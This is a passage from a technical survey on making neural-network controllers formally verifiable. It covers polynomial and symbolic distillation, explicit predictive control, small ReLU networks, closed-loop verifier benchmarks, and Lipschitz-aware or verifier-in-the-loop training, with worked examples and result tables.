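| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 4 | 153 | 540 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 8 | 4,845 | none found in 2 hours |

Raising the polynomial degree adds almost no computation when the plant has two or four variables. With 16 variables, the matrix for degree 8 has nearly 12 million distinct entries. The largest plant that Zhu and colleagues proved safe had 18 variables, and they used an invariant of degree 4.

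The problem stays convex only if the controller is fixed while the solver searches for V or the invariant. If both are unknown, the conditions contain products of unknown coefficients, and methods usually have to alternate between improving one and the other. Even so, polynomial controllers do not need a teacher. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) credits Jarvis-Wloszek and colleagues with using sum-of-squares programs to obtain a polynomial controller and its Lyapunov function together.

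A neural network teacher can still make a simple controller easier to find. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear controller directly to keep a pendulum upright with actions between −1 and 1, but neither reinforcement learning nor random search succeeded, despite many attempts at tuning. When they trained a neural network first and fitted a linear controller to it, they quickly found one that met both requirements.

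If the solver finds no certificate, the controller may still be stable. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) also cites a polynomial system that is stable from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

Sums of squares can also verify some neural networks directly, which weakens the case for distilling them into polynomials. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) uses the fact that a ReLU neuron with input z and output y satisfies three polynomial conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Adding these conditions for every neuron lets the solver search for a Lyapunov function with the original network as the controller. The paper's examples include plants with up to 50 state variables and networks with several hundred neurons and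 up to 30 layers, though these maximums may come from different examples.

### Sparse polynomials

In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) distilled neural policies into cubic polynomials with few terms. They fitted a coefficient to every monomial up to degree three by regularised linear regression, dropped the terms with small coefficients, and refitted the rest. They repeated this on random samples of the data and took the median of each coefficient, which makes the result less sensitive to noise.

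The training states come from simulated runs of the neural policy in a plant model that was also fitted to data. Added random noise spreads the states over a band around each trajectory. This teaches the student to respond to small deviations, but unlike DAgger, the method does not collect the states that the student itself reaches.

A small polynomial can handle cart-pole swing-up, where the pole starts hanging down, a much harder task than keeping an upright pole balanced. The polynomial student had at most 55 coefficients, while the network had 4,674 parameters. The two behaved much alike in 15 runs from slightly different starting states, and the student's actions were smoother.

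The student did much worse when the task was to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a flowing fluid by rotating the cylinder. It reduced drag by 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network. The network had learned to switch almost instantly between maximum rotation in one direction and the other. Its action is close to a step function of the two measured variables, and a cubic can only approximate a step with a gentle slope. The student therefore applied weak control in a wide band of states where the network used full power. In a test run, the student also drifted into states that the training data barely covered and had difficulty returning to the network's cycle.

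Zolman and colleagues did not prove anything about these students. They suggest, as future work, sum-of-squares constraints that would force the fitted policy to stabilize the plant. For cart-pole, this would first require rewriting the plant in polynomial form. One common way is to treat the sine and cosine of the pole's angle as two variables whose squares add to 1, then multiply through to clear the fractions.

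The library also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A full cubic library has 10 terms for 2 inputs, 56 for 5, 165 for 8 and 1,771 for 20. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) lists poor scaling to high-dimensional systems as a current weakness of SINDy-RL. Zolman and colleagues propose compressing the state into fewer variables first, but a proof would also have to account for what the compression discards.

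### Symbolic formulas and proofs of failure

Symbolic regression searches over the structure of a formula as well as its coefficients. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) used it to distil networks that swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole. An evolutionary algorithm built formulas from the inputs using addition, multiplication and division to match each network's actions on states from its training history. Imitation alone gave poor returns, so they tuned the constants to maximise return directly.

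The resulting formulas had average returns comparable to the networks', but Cyranka and colleagues found more starting states from which the formulas failed for a long time. In some cases the plant repeated the same cycle forever without reaching its target. Small distilled networks had fewer such failures than the formulas, and the original deep networks had fewer still. The comparison covers only two simple plants, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it gives reason to doubt that simplicity alone makes a controller more robust.

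They proved that these failures exist, which takes a different kind of argument from a safety proof. In a cycle of m states, each state must follow from the one before, and the first from the last, which gives m equations. A computer search finds an approximate solution. Interval arithmetic, which bounds every rounding error, then shows that a version of Newton's method maps a small ball around this solution into itself and brings any two points in the ball closer together. The ball must therefore contain exactly one true solution. The method also works for some neural policies, and they used it to prove that such a cycle exists in a closed-loop system controlled by a deep network.

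These proofs apply to the simulator's equations with a particular time step. Cyranka and colleagues varied the time step and integration method in their tests, because a controller that works only with the simulator settings it was trained on is unlikely to transfer to a real machine.

Formulas for continuous actions can also contain functions that sum-of-squares methods are not designed to handle. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distils policies for radio networks by training a second neural network to generate formulas. One example formula sets bandwidth to log(1 + backlog) divided by the load on the cell. An engineer can see from this that a longer queue gets more bandwidth, but that each further increase in the queue adds less. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so a proof would need either an approximation with bounded error or a different method.

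### Piecewise-affine laws from predictive control

Piecewise-affine controllers can represent saturation exactly. They also arise from model predictive control, a standard method that uses a model of the plant to plan the best actions over the next N steps. It applies the first action, then plans again from the new state. For a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the optimal action is a continuous piecewise-affine function of the state. Explicit predictive control computes this function in advance, so the machine only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply that region's formula. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) applies the idea to controlling a satellite's orientation.

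The plant next x = 1.2x + u, with actions between −1 and 1, shows where the regions come from. In this example, the controller plans one step ahead and minimises (next x)² + (5/7)u². Without the limits, the best action is −0.7x. When |x| is above 1.43, that action would exceed a limit, so the best allowed action is the limit itself. The law therefore has three regions, with u = 1, u = −0.7x and u = −1. In general, a region consists of states for which the same constraints are active, meaning that the best plan is exactly at those limits. Once the active constraints are known, the optimal plan solves a set of linear equations, so it depends linearly on the state.

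Stability can be checked one region at a time, here with V = |x|. For x between 0 and 1.43, the next state is 0.5x, so V halves. For x between 1.43 and 4.9, V changes by (1.2x − 1) − x = 0.2x − 1. This increases with x, so its largest value is −0.02, at x = 4.9. V therefore falls in both regions and, by symmetry, for negative x. The same argument works for any endpoint below 5, so it covers the plant's entire region of attraction.

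With more variables, the regions become polytopes. A linear function on a polytope has its maximum at a corner, so the check becomes a set of linear programs. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025) describes earlier methods that compute piecewise-affine Lyapunov functions by linear programming or from data at the corners of a partition.

An explicit law is an exact conversion of the predictive controller, so a proof about the law also covers the online controller if both use the same plant model and the online solver finds the exact optimum. A proof about an approximate copy would need a bound on the copy's error before it could apply to the online controller.

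Exactness becomes harder to achieve as the horizon grows. With one actuator that has an upper and a lower limit, each planned action can be at either limit or between them, so a horizon of N steps has up to 3ᴺ combinations. That is 243 for N = 5 and 531,441 for N = 12, although many never occur. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) notes that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially for problems with many constraints and state variables. Piecewise-affine plants are harder still, because the plan must also account for which of the plant's regions each future state is in.

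Several methods reduce the number of regions or avoid listing them all:

- Merging regions helps because only the first planned action reaches the plant, so many regions can share the same formula. *Learning explicit predictive controllers* (2021) merges such regions but still considers explicit laws attractive mainly for short horizons. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) estimates the memory required by counting each distinct boundary and formula only once.
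- Sampling avoids computing the full partition. The 2021 lattice method finds the local formula at selected states and combines these formulas with minimum and maximum operations, as in u = max(−1, min(1, −0.7x)). The result matches the original law at the sampled states and in regions around them, and under mild assumptions it matches everywhere.
- Learning a new partition can break the link with the horizon. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (2024) tested horizons from 5 to 12 steps on a small example. The size of its learned partition hardly depended on the horizon, while the number of regions in the explicit law scaled poorly. Its guarantee is that a plan within the constraints exists, which is weaker than stability.

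*Approximate explicit model predictive control via piecewise nonlinear system identification* (2016) reports that piecewise-affine approximations of curved control laws normally need an excessive number of regions. It uses nonlinear formulas in each region to reduce that number.

The closed-loop proof can grow faster than the controller because one step from a region may end in any of several others. A control law with 1,000 regions can require checking up to a million pairs of regions. Decision trees with linear leaves have the same problem, and their actions can also jump at a threshold, whereas the explicit control law for a linear plant is continuous.

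Even with few regions, no algorithm can decide stability in every case. Korda points out that asymptotic stability is undecidable for a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network, which is a piecewise-affine function. Practical methods therefore solve a narrower problem. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026), for example, looks for a Lyapunov function only within a bounded region and assumes the closed loop has a single equilibrium.

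## Deliberately small ReLU networks

A ReLU network is also a piecewise-affine controller. Each neuron either passes its input along (on) or outputs zero (off). For any fixed on/off pattern, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ such patterns, so the most direct way to limit the number of cases in a proof is to use fewer neurons.

A common teacher for a plant with four state variables has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one output. The first layer has 4 × 256 weights and 256 constants, the second has 256 × 256 weights and 256 constants, and the output has 256 weights and one constant, for a total of 67,329 parameters. Its 512 hidden neurons have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible activation patterns. A student with one hidden layer of 8 neurons has 49 parameters and at most 256 patterns.

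### A proof with three cases

A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. An example is the controller u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1) for a plant whose state x becomes 1.2x + u at each step.

| State | relu(x + 1) | relu(x − 1) | Action | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | off | off | 1 | 1.2x + 1 |
| −1 < x ≤ 1 | on | off | −x | 0.2x |
| x > 1 | on | on | −1 | 1.2x − 1 |

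The network is a proportional controller, u = −x, that saturates at ±1. The fourth activation pattern, with the first neuron off and the second on, never occurs because x would have to be both at most −1 and above 1.

In the middle case, each step multiplies x by 0.2, so the state stays in that case and converges to zero. If x is between 1 and 5, the formula gives 5 − next x = 1.2(5 − x), so the gap between x and 5 grows by a fifth at each step. The state therefore falls to 1 or less after finitely many steps (21 from x = 4.9, for example). It can't overshoot zero, because the next x is always above 0.2. The same argument holds for negative x with the signs reversed.

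This proves that x returns to zero from every starting state strictly between −5 and 5. No controller with the same action limits can bring x back to zero from a wider range, so two neurons are enough to cover the plant's entire region of attraction. The proof needs no over-approximation because the closed loop is exactly affine in each case.

Geometry rules out most patterns in larger networks too. A neuron in the first layer switches at a single point if there is one input, along a line if there are two, and along a flat surface in higher dimensions. With n neurons in one layer and d inputs, these boundaries divide the state space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For two neurons and one input, the sum is 3. For 500 neurons, it is 2.6 billion with 4 inputs and about 5 × 10²³ with 12, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰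 (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) possible combinations of on and off neurons if geometry is ignored.

### How to obtain a small network

One option is to train a small network from scratch, either on rewards or by imitating another controller. Another is to distil a large network (the teacher) into one with fewer or narrower layers (the student). The teacher's weights do not fit the new layers, so the student usually starts untrained and learns from the teacher's outputs.

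Pruning removes neurons or weights from an existing network. A neuron can be removed without changing the network's output on the states of interest if it is always on or always off there. In the example above, when x stays between −0.9 and 0.9, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. Deleting the second and folding the first into the output leaves u = −x, which has no neurons and matches the original network on that interval. Closed-loop trajectories that start in the interval stay in it.

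Most pruning removes parts that have little effect, rather than none, so the pruned network needs its own proof, as a pruned decision tree does. Removing individual weights also simplifies a proof less than removing neurons does, because a neuron with few weights can still switch on and off.

Engineers can also simplify the architecture before distillation, for example by replacing types of layers that their verifier does not support.

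### R4V: shrinking driving networks in 2019

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces R4V, a tool that automates this process. The user specifies which layers to drop, which to scale down, and which residual blocks to "linearize". A residual block adds its input to its output, and linearizing it removes this shortcut. R4V then adjusts the neighbouring layers so that their sizes match, and trains the new network to reproduce the original's outputs. Training took about 11 hours on average. The new network is meant to replace the original on the vehicle, so a proof about it applies to the network in use.

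Shriver and colleagues tested R4V on two networks that were very large for the verifiers of the time. DAVE-2, which has 82,669 neurons, computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. DroNet, which has over 475,000, computes a steering angle and a probability of collision for a drone. Each of the ten local properties for DAVE-2 requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the angle recorded for a test image when no pixel value differs from that image by more than 2. The 20 properties for DroNet are similar, and half of them concern collisions.

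The table shows the results of dropping different layers of DAVE-2 and checking each smaller network with the Neurify verifier. The error is the mean squared difference between the smaller network's steering angles and the original's.

| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error | Outcome for the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 inconclusive, 5.6 hours each on average |
| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proven, just under 3 hours each |
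| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proven, 3 inconclusive, 1 timed out |
| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proven, less than 3 hours each |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proven in seconds |

Removing 1.5% of the neurons turned ten inconclusive results into proofs. The network with 77,933 neurons was harder to verify than the one with 81,405, so in this case the choice of which layers to remove matters more than the number of neurons removed.

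The proofs for the 11-neuron network are much less useful. Its error is about twenty times that of the best student, and a version with 161 neurons has the same error. Both networks may barely respond to the image, in which case small pixel changes would hardly move the steering angle.

R4V also made it possible to use verifiers that did not support the original networks. Reluplex did not support DAVE-2's convolutional layers. R4V removed those layers at the same error of 0.062, and Reluplex then proved all ten properties in under a minute each. ERAN, which did not support DroNet's residual blocks, proved 8 of the 20 properties for a simplified DroNet. Shriver and colleagues count the other 12 as false, but ERAN computes over-approximations, so some of them may be true.

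The least successful case was DroNet with the verifier Planet, which finished checking none of the 20 properties within a day. After Shriver and colleagues dropped layers and shrank the input image from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, Planet finished three.

Verifiers that check a network on its own have improved a great deal since then. The extended track of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the vggnet16 benchmark, named after an image classifier with well over 100 million weights. R4V's results also don't establish where the car goes, because every property concerns the network's response to a single image.

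### Small actors that are also programs

Distillation is unnecessary if reinforcement learning can train a small network directly. Actor-critic algorithms make this easier because they train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return. Training uses the critic's estimates to update the actor's weights, but only the actor runs on the machine, so the critic can be as large as necessary.

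Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, trained actors with as few as one hidden neuron alongside critics with two layers of 256. They then translated each actor into a program made of if-statements and linear formulas. The translation tests one neuron at a time, like the exact conversion to decision trees by Chang and colleagues. The two-neuron controller becomes this program:

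```
if x + 1 <= 0:
    if x - 1 <= 0: u = 1
    else:          u = x
else:
    if x - 1 <= 0: u = -x
    else:          u = -1
```

Orfanos and Lelis prove that the program and the network give the same output for every input, so a proof about one also holds for the other. Their method does not check for branches that no state can reach, such as the line u = x above, whereas Chang and colleagues' method leaves them out.

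In a task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, an actor with one hidden neuron had an average return of 92.8, where 90 counts as solving the task. Its program has one test and two formulas. The test depends mostly on velocity, and one formula produces a large action that is clipped to the car's motor limits. Orfanos and Lelis therefore simplified the program by hand to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left, otherwise accelerate right". This rule had a return of 92.2 and is much easier to read, but it is a different policy, so a proof about the network would not cover it.

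The exact program doubles in size with every neuron. Six neurons give up to 64 formulas per action, and 32 neurons give up to about 4.3 billion. The larger actors performed better on most of the eight tasks, but their full programs were too large to write out. On a simulated two-legged runner, for example, the larger actor's return was 11,428, against 7,741 for the smaller one. In 100 test episodes, the larger actors used only about 200 to 5,000 patterns of active neurons, depending on the task. Orfanos and Lelis kept only the branches for those patterns, and the returns they report for 32 neurons are for these shortened programs.

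A shortened program no longer computes the same function as the network. The two agree in the states that the episodes visited, but, as with pruned trees, the branch for a rare and dangerous state may be missing. A proof about the shortened program would apply to the network only if it also showed that the loop never reaches a state whose branch is missing. Verifying the 32-neuron network directly may be simpler, since it is small.

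In six of the eight tasks, the program passes its final formula through a tanh function to limit the action. This means the controller is no longer piecewise-affine, and the verifier has to bound the tanh. Each test in the program also combines all the measurements, which makes it harder to read. Penalizing the size of the weights during training can set many of them to zero, but this works well only with a single hidden layer, because neurons in later layers combine the formulas of earlier ones. Orfanos and Lelis did not test whether people can follow the programs.

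### What closed-loop verifiers can handle in 2026

The latest competition for closed-loop tools gives a good idea of their current limits. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, whose controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Three of the tools verified a model car steered by one layer of 500 ReLU neurons in 7 to 11 seconds each. Two verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three layers of 64 neurons, though one took almost an hour. No tool verified a spacecraft docking task whose controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, the same size as the common teacher described above. However, Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the nonlinear safety condition and consider the controller and plant relatively simple.

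### Why the number of neurons is a poor guide

The model car shows that the number of neurons can matter little. When Akinwande and colleagues analysed a discrete-time version of it, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided in the first pass over the closed loop, which allows at most 128 patterns. This is probably partly because the starting set is small, with the car's position varying by only 0.05 in each direction and its heading and speed by 0.01.

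The set of undecided neurons can also change from step to step. Suppose x starts between 2 and 3 under the two-neuron controller. Both neurons are on throughout this range, and also at the next step, when x is between 1.4 and 2.6. At the third step x is between 0.68 and 2.12, so the second neuron is undecided. It is still undecided at the fourth step, but from the fifth step onwards every possible x is below 1, so it stays off.

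Verification time can depend more on the number of state variables than on the size of the network. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the competition, took 10.5 seconds for the car's 500-neuron network and 3,466 seconds for the quadrotor's 192-neuron network. For the quadrotor, it had to divide the starting set into 1,024 boxes because six of the 12 variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Another tool, JuliaReach, could not prove the property for this set, but it succeeded in 10 seconds on a set with a trillionth of the volume, where those six variables started within 0.004 of zero.

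Long horizons make verification harder because over-approximation errors build up from step to step. The competition's cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property covers 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed because of this high frequency. Only a tool called CORA succeeded, and only for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

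With a large network, even a few control steps can be too many to verify. Akinwande and colleagues describe an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak for verifying a car that brakes using camera images. The method joins several control steps into one large convolutional network before verifying it, and it could handle at most three steps. For one controller, it left 38.7% of the combinations of speed and distance undecided.

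The plant can also be the bottleneck. The algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues can split a neuron into its on and off cases, or divide the range of a state variable to bound the plant's equations more tightly. It uses whichever seems likely to improve the bounds more. On the competition benchmarks it never split a neuron, because most of the looseness came from the plant. A smaller controller would probably have made little difference there.

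Networks of the same size can differ greatly in how long they take to verify. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using either of two controllers that each have two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, which favours actions that change little across each set. Penalizing a student's Lipschitz constant during distillation has a similar aim. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach and another tool, immrax, verified only the second.

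## Training a network so that it can be verified

A network can become easier to verify without becoming smaller, as the two equally large robot controllers in the 2026 competition showed. Designers who plan for verification from the start may train a smoother network, in which a small change in the state never causes a large change in the action. They may also train a network on which the verifier's bounds are tight, or train the network together with its own certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. Only the last approach produces a closed-loop proof directly, while the other two make a proof easier to find.

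### Lipschitz limits

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the action and the change in state that caused it. For u = −0.7x it is 0.7. Finding the exact constant of a network takes a lot of computation, so most methods compute an upper bound layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU and tanh neurons never enlarge a difference between two inputs, and sigmoid neurons shrink it to a quarter or less. The bound for the whole network is the product of the norms of its layers, with a factor of 1/4 for each sigmoid layer.

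This product can be well above the true constant. In the two-neuron controller u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1), the first-layer weights are (1, 1) and the output weights are (−1, 1). Both vectors have norm √2, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because the slope is −1 in the middle range and 0 elsewhere. Rescaling the weights can't bring the product below 2, because each neuron has to change the slope by 1.

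Designers can limit the bound with a penalty or a hard cap. A penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the bound. Training balances this term against the others, so the designer learns the bound's final value only at the end, though the computed bound is still valid. A hard cap builds the limit into the architecture, for example by dividing any weight matrix by its norm when the norm exceeds 1. Every network of this form has a constant of at most 1. However, the cap applies to the product of the norms, so a cap of 1 would exclude the two-neuron controller even though its true constant is exactly 1.

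Any Lipschitz limit also restricts how strongly the controller can react. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + u, where x is the current state and u is the control action, which is zero at x = 0. If |x| is at most r and a verifier uses only the Lipschitz constant L to bound the action, then |u| is at most Lr, so naive interval arithmetic multiplies the range by 1.2 + L at each step. But for L up to 1.2, the best controller with that constant multiplies the true error by 1.2 − L.

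| Lipschitz constant | Growth of the naive bounds in ten steps | Best possible change in the error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,656-fold | × 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 613-fold | × 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 58-fold | × 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 29-fold | × 1 |

A smaller Lipschitz constant slows the growth of the bounds but weakens the controller. At 0.2 or below, no controller can stabilize the plant, because |next x| is at least 1.2|x| − 0.2|x| = |x|. Even at 0.2, the bounds grow 29-fold, because the constant limits the size of the action but not its direction. A proof of stability therefore needs more than the controller's Lipschitz constant.

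On real robots, engineers usually limit a policy's Lipschitz constant to get smoother motion and less motor wear, rather than to make the policy easier to verify. These policies normally have no closed-loop proof.

### Distillation with two losses

In 2019, Fan, Huang and colleagues made the network's Lipschitz constant, L, part of distillation in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. They had noticed that L strongly affects ReachNN, a verifier that replaces the network with a polynomial and bounds the difference between the two. ReachNN measures the difference at a grid of sample points, then adds an allowance in case it is larger elsewhere. For a box with sides w₁, w₂, … and p samples along each side, the allowance is L√(w₁² + w₂² + …)/p. On a square with sides of 0.1, keeping the allowance below 0.01 takes about 17,500 samples if L is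 9.34 and about 30 million if L is 390. The gap between these sample counts widens with more state variables, because the number of samples grows as L to the power of the number of variables.

To test the effect, they trained networks with different constants to imitate the same optimal controller for a plant with two state variables. Each of the three verifiers had to prove that the plant reaches a target region from a small starting box. The networks for the three verifiers used different types of neurons, so only comparisons within a verifier are fair.

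| Verifier | Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.34 | proven | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | inconclusive | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | 390 | inconclusive | 13 hours |
| Verisig | 11.3 | inconclusive | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | 100 | inconclusive | 11.2 s |
| Verisig | 400 | inconclusive | 3.0 s |
| Sherlock | 8.3 | proven | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | 50 | proven | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | 93.6 | proven | 6.0 s |

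Verisig doesn't use the constant, but its reachable sets still expanded faster when the constant was larger. Its time in the last case was short only because it stopped early. Sherlock was barely affected, although its networks covered a narrower range of constants. Fan and colleagues take Sherlock's result as evidence that the other tools' sets grew because of over-approximation, not because the plant behaved worse. How much a low constant helps therefore depends on the verifier.

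The distillation method minimizes two losses. One is the average squared difference between the student's actions and the teacher's. The other is (L − L_target)², where L is the student's layer-by-layer bound. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so any gain in verifiability comes from its weights, not its size.

Adding the imitation and Lipschitz losses with fixed weights is simplest, but good weights are hard to find, so Fan and colleagues compare the two losses' gradients at every training step. If their dot product is positive, one step can reduce both losses, and the method moves along the direction halfway between the gradients. If the dot product is negative, the method removes the part of the imitation gradient that conflicts with the Lipschitz gradient and follows the rest.

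Suppose a network has two weights, the imitation loss has gradient (1, 0) and the Lipschitz loss has gradient (−1, 1). Training moves against the gradient. The sum of the gradients is (0, 1), which reduces the Lipschitz loss but does not reduce the imitation loss. Doubling the weight on the Lipschitz loss gives (−1, 2), which makes imitation worse. The rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the imitation loss and, for a small enough step, leaves the Lipschitz loss unchanged. Imitation therefore has priority when the two conflict. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to train students that help to verify image-based teachers.

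In *ReachNN*, Fan, Huang and colleagues built this distillation into a faster version of the verifier. If a check is inconclusive, the user can have the tool retrain the network and check it again. The first row of the table describes a task in which the plant must reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, using a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

| Task | Neurons | Before distillation | After distillation |
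|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and avoid | ReLU and tanh | inconclusive, 12,718 s | proven, 103 s |
| Benchmark 1 | tanh | inconclusive, 76 s | proven, 70 s |
| Benchmark 2 | tanh | inconclusive, 71 s | proven, 69 s |
| Benchmark 6 | ReLU | proven, 1,126 s | proven, 12 s |
| Benchmark 6 | ReLU and tanh | proven, 1,410 s | proven, 674 s |

These times exclude distillation, which took 245 seconds on average. With distillation included, the first task is about 37 times faster rather than 123 times. For benchmarks 1 and 2, the total time rises, but there is now a proof, which there was not before.

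Fan and colleagues do not report the return or control cost of the retrained networks. In the first task, only a tolerance of 0.4 on the imitation error limited how far the student could depart from the teacher.

### Cocktail: mixing experts before distilling them

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measured both control quality and verifiability. The method starts with several existing controllers, called experts, which need not be very good. Reinforcement learning trains a network to weight each expert according to the current state. The action is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, clipped to the actuator's limits. The reward heavily penalizes leaving the safe region and mildly penalizes large actions.

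Mixing the experts helped because they failed from different starting states. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, the two experts kept the system safe in 85% and 79% of 500 runs from random starting states, and the mixture did so in 98%. But the tools of the time could not verify a combination of two controllers and a weighting network, so Wang and colleagues distilled the mixture into a single network.

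During training, their "robust" distillation shifts every measurement, with a certain probability, by a fixed amount in whichever direction most increases the student's error. The student must still output the teacher's action for the unshifted state. This discourages sharp changes between neighbouring states without computing the Lipschitz constant during training. A penalty also keeps the weights small. The table compares this student with one trained by plain distillation from the same mixture. Control energy is the total size of the actions over a run, averaged over the safe starts.

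| Plant | Lipschitz constant, plain → robust | Safe starts, plain → robust | Control energy, plain → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator (2 variables) | 20.5 → 7.6 | 98.4% → 98.8% | 94.6 → 86.2 |
| Three-variable plant | 12.1 → 7.1 | 97.6% → 99% | 12.3 → 11.8 |
| Cart-pole (4 variables) | 126.1 → 72.5 | 99% → 98.6% | 29.0 → 27.7 |

The smoother students used less energy and were about as safe, with two fewer safe runs out of 500 on cart-pole. But a lower constant isn't always better. One expert for the three-variable plant, a polynomial controller, had a constant of 0.72, by far the smallest on that plant, yet it was safe from 88.6% of starts, the lowest share of any controller tested there. The cart-pole students still needed constants many times higher than the other students did. The scales of the plants differ, but this fits the one-line example, in which the controller of an unstable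 plant must react with at least a certain strength.

For the oscillator, computing an invariant set took about 32 minutes with the robust student and about 11 hours with the plain one, and the robust student's set was larger. The proof covers safety, not convergence to zero, and in simulation the trajectories settled near (0.5, 0). For the three-variable plant, the verifier ran out of memory after 12 steps with the plain student. With the robust student it completed 15 steps within minutes, but those steps cover only 0.75 seconds, from a starting box at most 0.01 wide. Wang and colleagues report no proof for cart-pole.

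They also tested the students with false measurements, shifted by 10% to 15% of each variable's range in the most harmful direction. On cart-pole, the robust student stayed safe from 96% of starts and the plain one from 92.2%. On the oscillator, the plain student's energy use rose about ninefold, while the robust student's rose by half. These results are from simulation, because the over-approximation error was too large for a proof under such disturbances.

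### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Lowering a network's Lipschitz constant is an indirect way to tighten a verifier's bounds, because the bounds also depend on how the network computes its output. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the magnitude of the action u = −0.7x by 0.7. If a network computes the same action as x − 1.7x, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives 2.7.

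A more direct approach runs the verifier during training and puts its output into the loss. This is possible because verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN compute bounds from ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so the gradients of the bounds with respect to the controller's weights can be calculated. The approach needs no teacher, and the trained network is the one that runs on the machine. But it needs plant equations that the verifier can bound, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only a simulator.

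The verifier used during training affects which controller is learned. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + u, the controller is u = −kx, and the loss is the width of the computed range for the next state when x starts between −1 and 1. A verifier that carries linear formulas through the calculation gets the exact width, 2|1.2 − k|. Starting from k = 0.3, training increases k towards 1.2, which brings the state to zero in one step. Naive interval arithmetic bounds 1.2x and −kx separately and gives a width of 2(1.2 + |k|), which is smallest at k = 0. Training on those bounds would reduce k to 0, leaving the plant uncontrolled, and any nonzero state would grow without limit.

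*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) uses linear bounds and no reward. In every training round, the verifier computes a box around the reachable states at each time step. The loss falls when the boxes are close to the goal or overlap it, and rises when they overlap obstacles. Another term penalizes the volume of the boxes, which keeps them tight even with a fast verifier that doesn't split the starting set.

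They first trained a controller for a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with position and heading as its state and speed and turning rate as its actions. Each state variable started within 0.1 of a given value, and the vehicle had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. A linear-plus-constant policy did this in every sampled run, but its computed boxes touched an obstacle, so there was no proof that it always would. A network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, trained for 20,000 rounds, reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of its boxes touched an obstacle. An earlier method, which estimated the gradients numerically, did not perform well on this task. It worked on the Van der Pol oscillator, but training took 188 seconds, compared with 45 for the new method.

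The effect of the volume term is the clearest evidence that tight bounds and good control are separate aims. For another start and goal, Chaudhury and colleagues trained one network with a weight of 0.05 on volume and another with a weight of 4. The two behaved almost identically in sampled runs, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the second. Getting similarly tight bounds for the first would require a slower verifier. Verification speed matters most if the machine has to repeat the check while it runs, for instance because obstacles have moved.

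A further loss term encouraged the boxes to stop changing late in the run. In one experiment, the box at step 23 was entirely inside the box at step 22, so the step-22 box is an invariant set. Its positions range from 8.4 to 13.9 along one axis and from −0.55 to 0.46 along the other. The goal was a square with sides of 1 centred on (12, 0). The vehicle therefore provably stays near the goal forever, but the proof does not rule out its drifting out of the goal.

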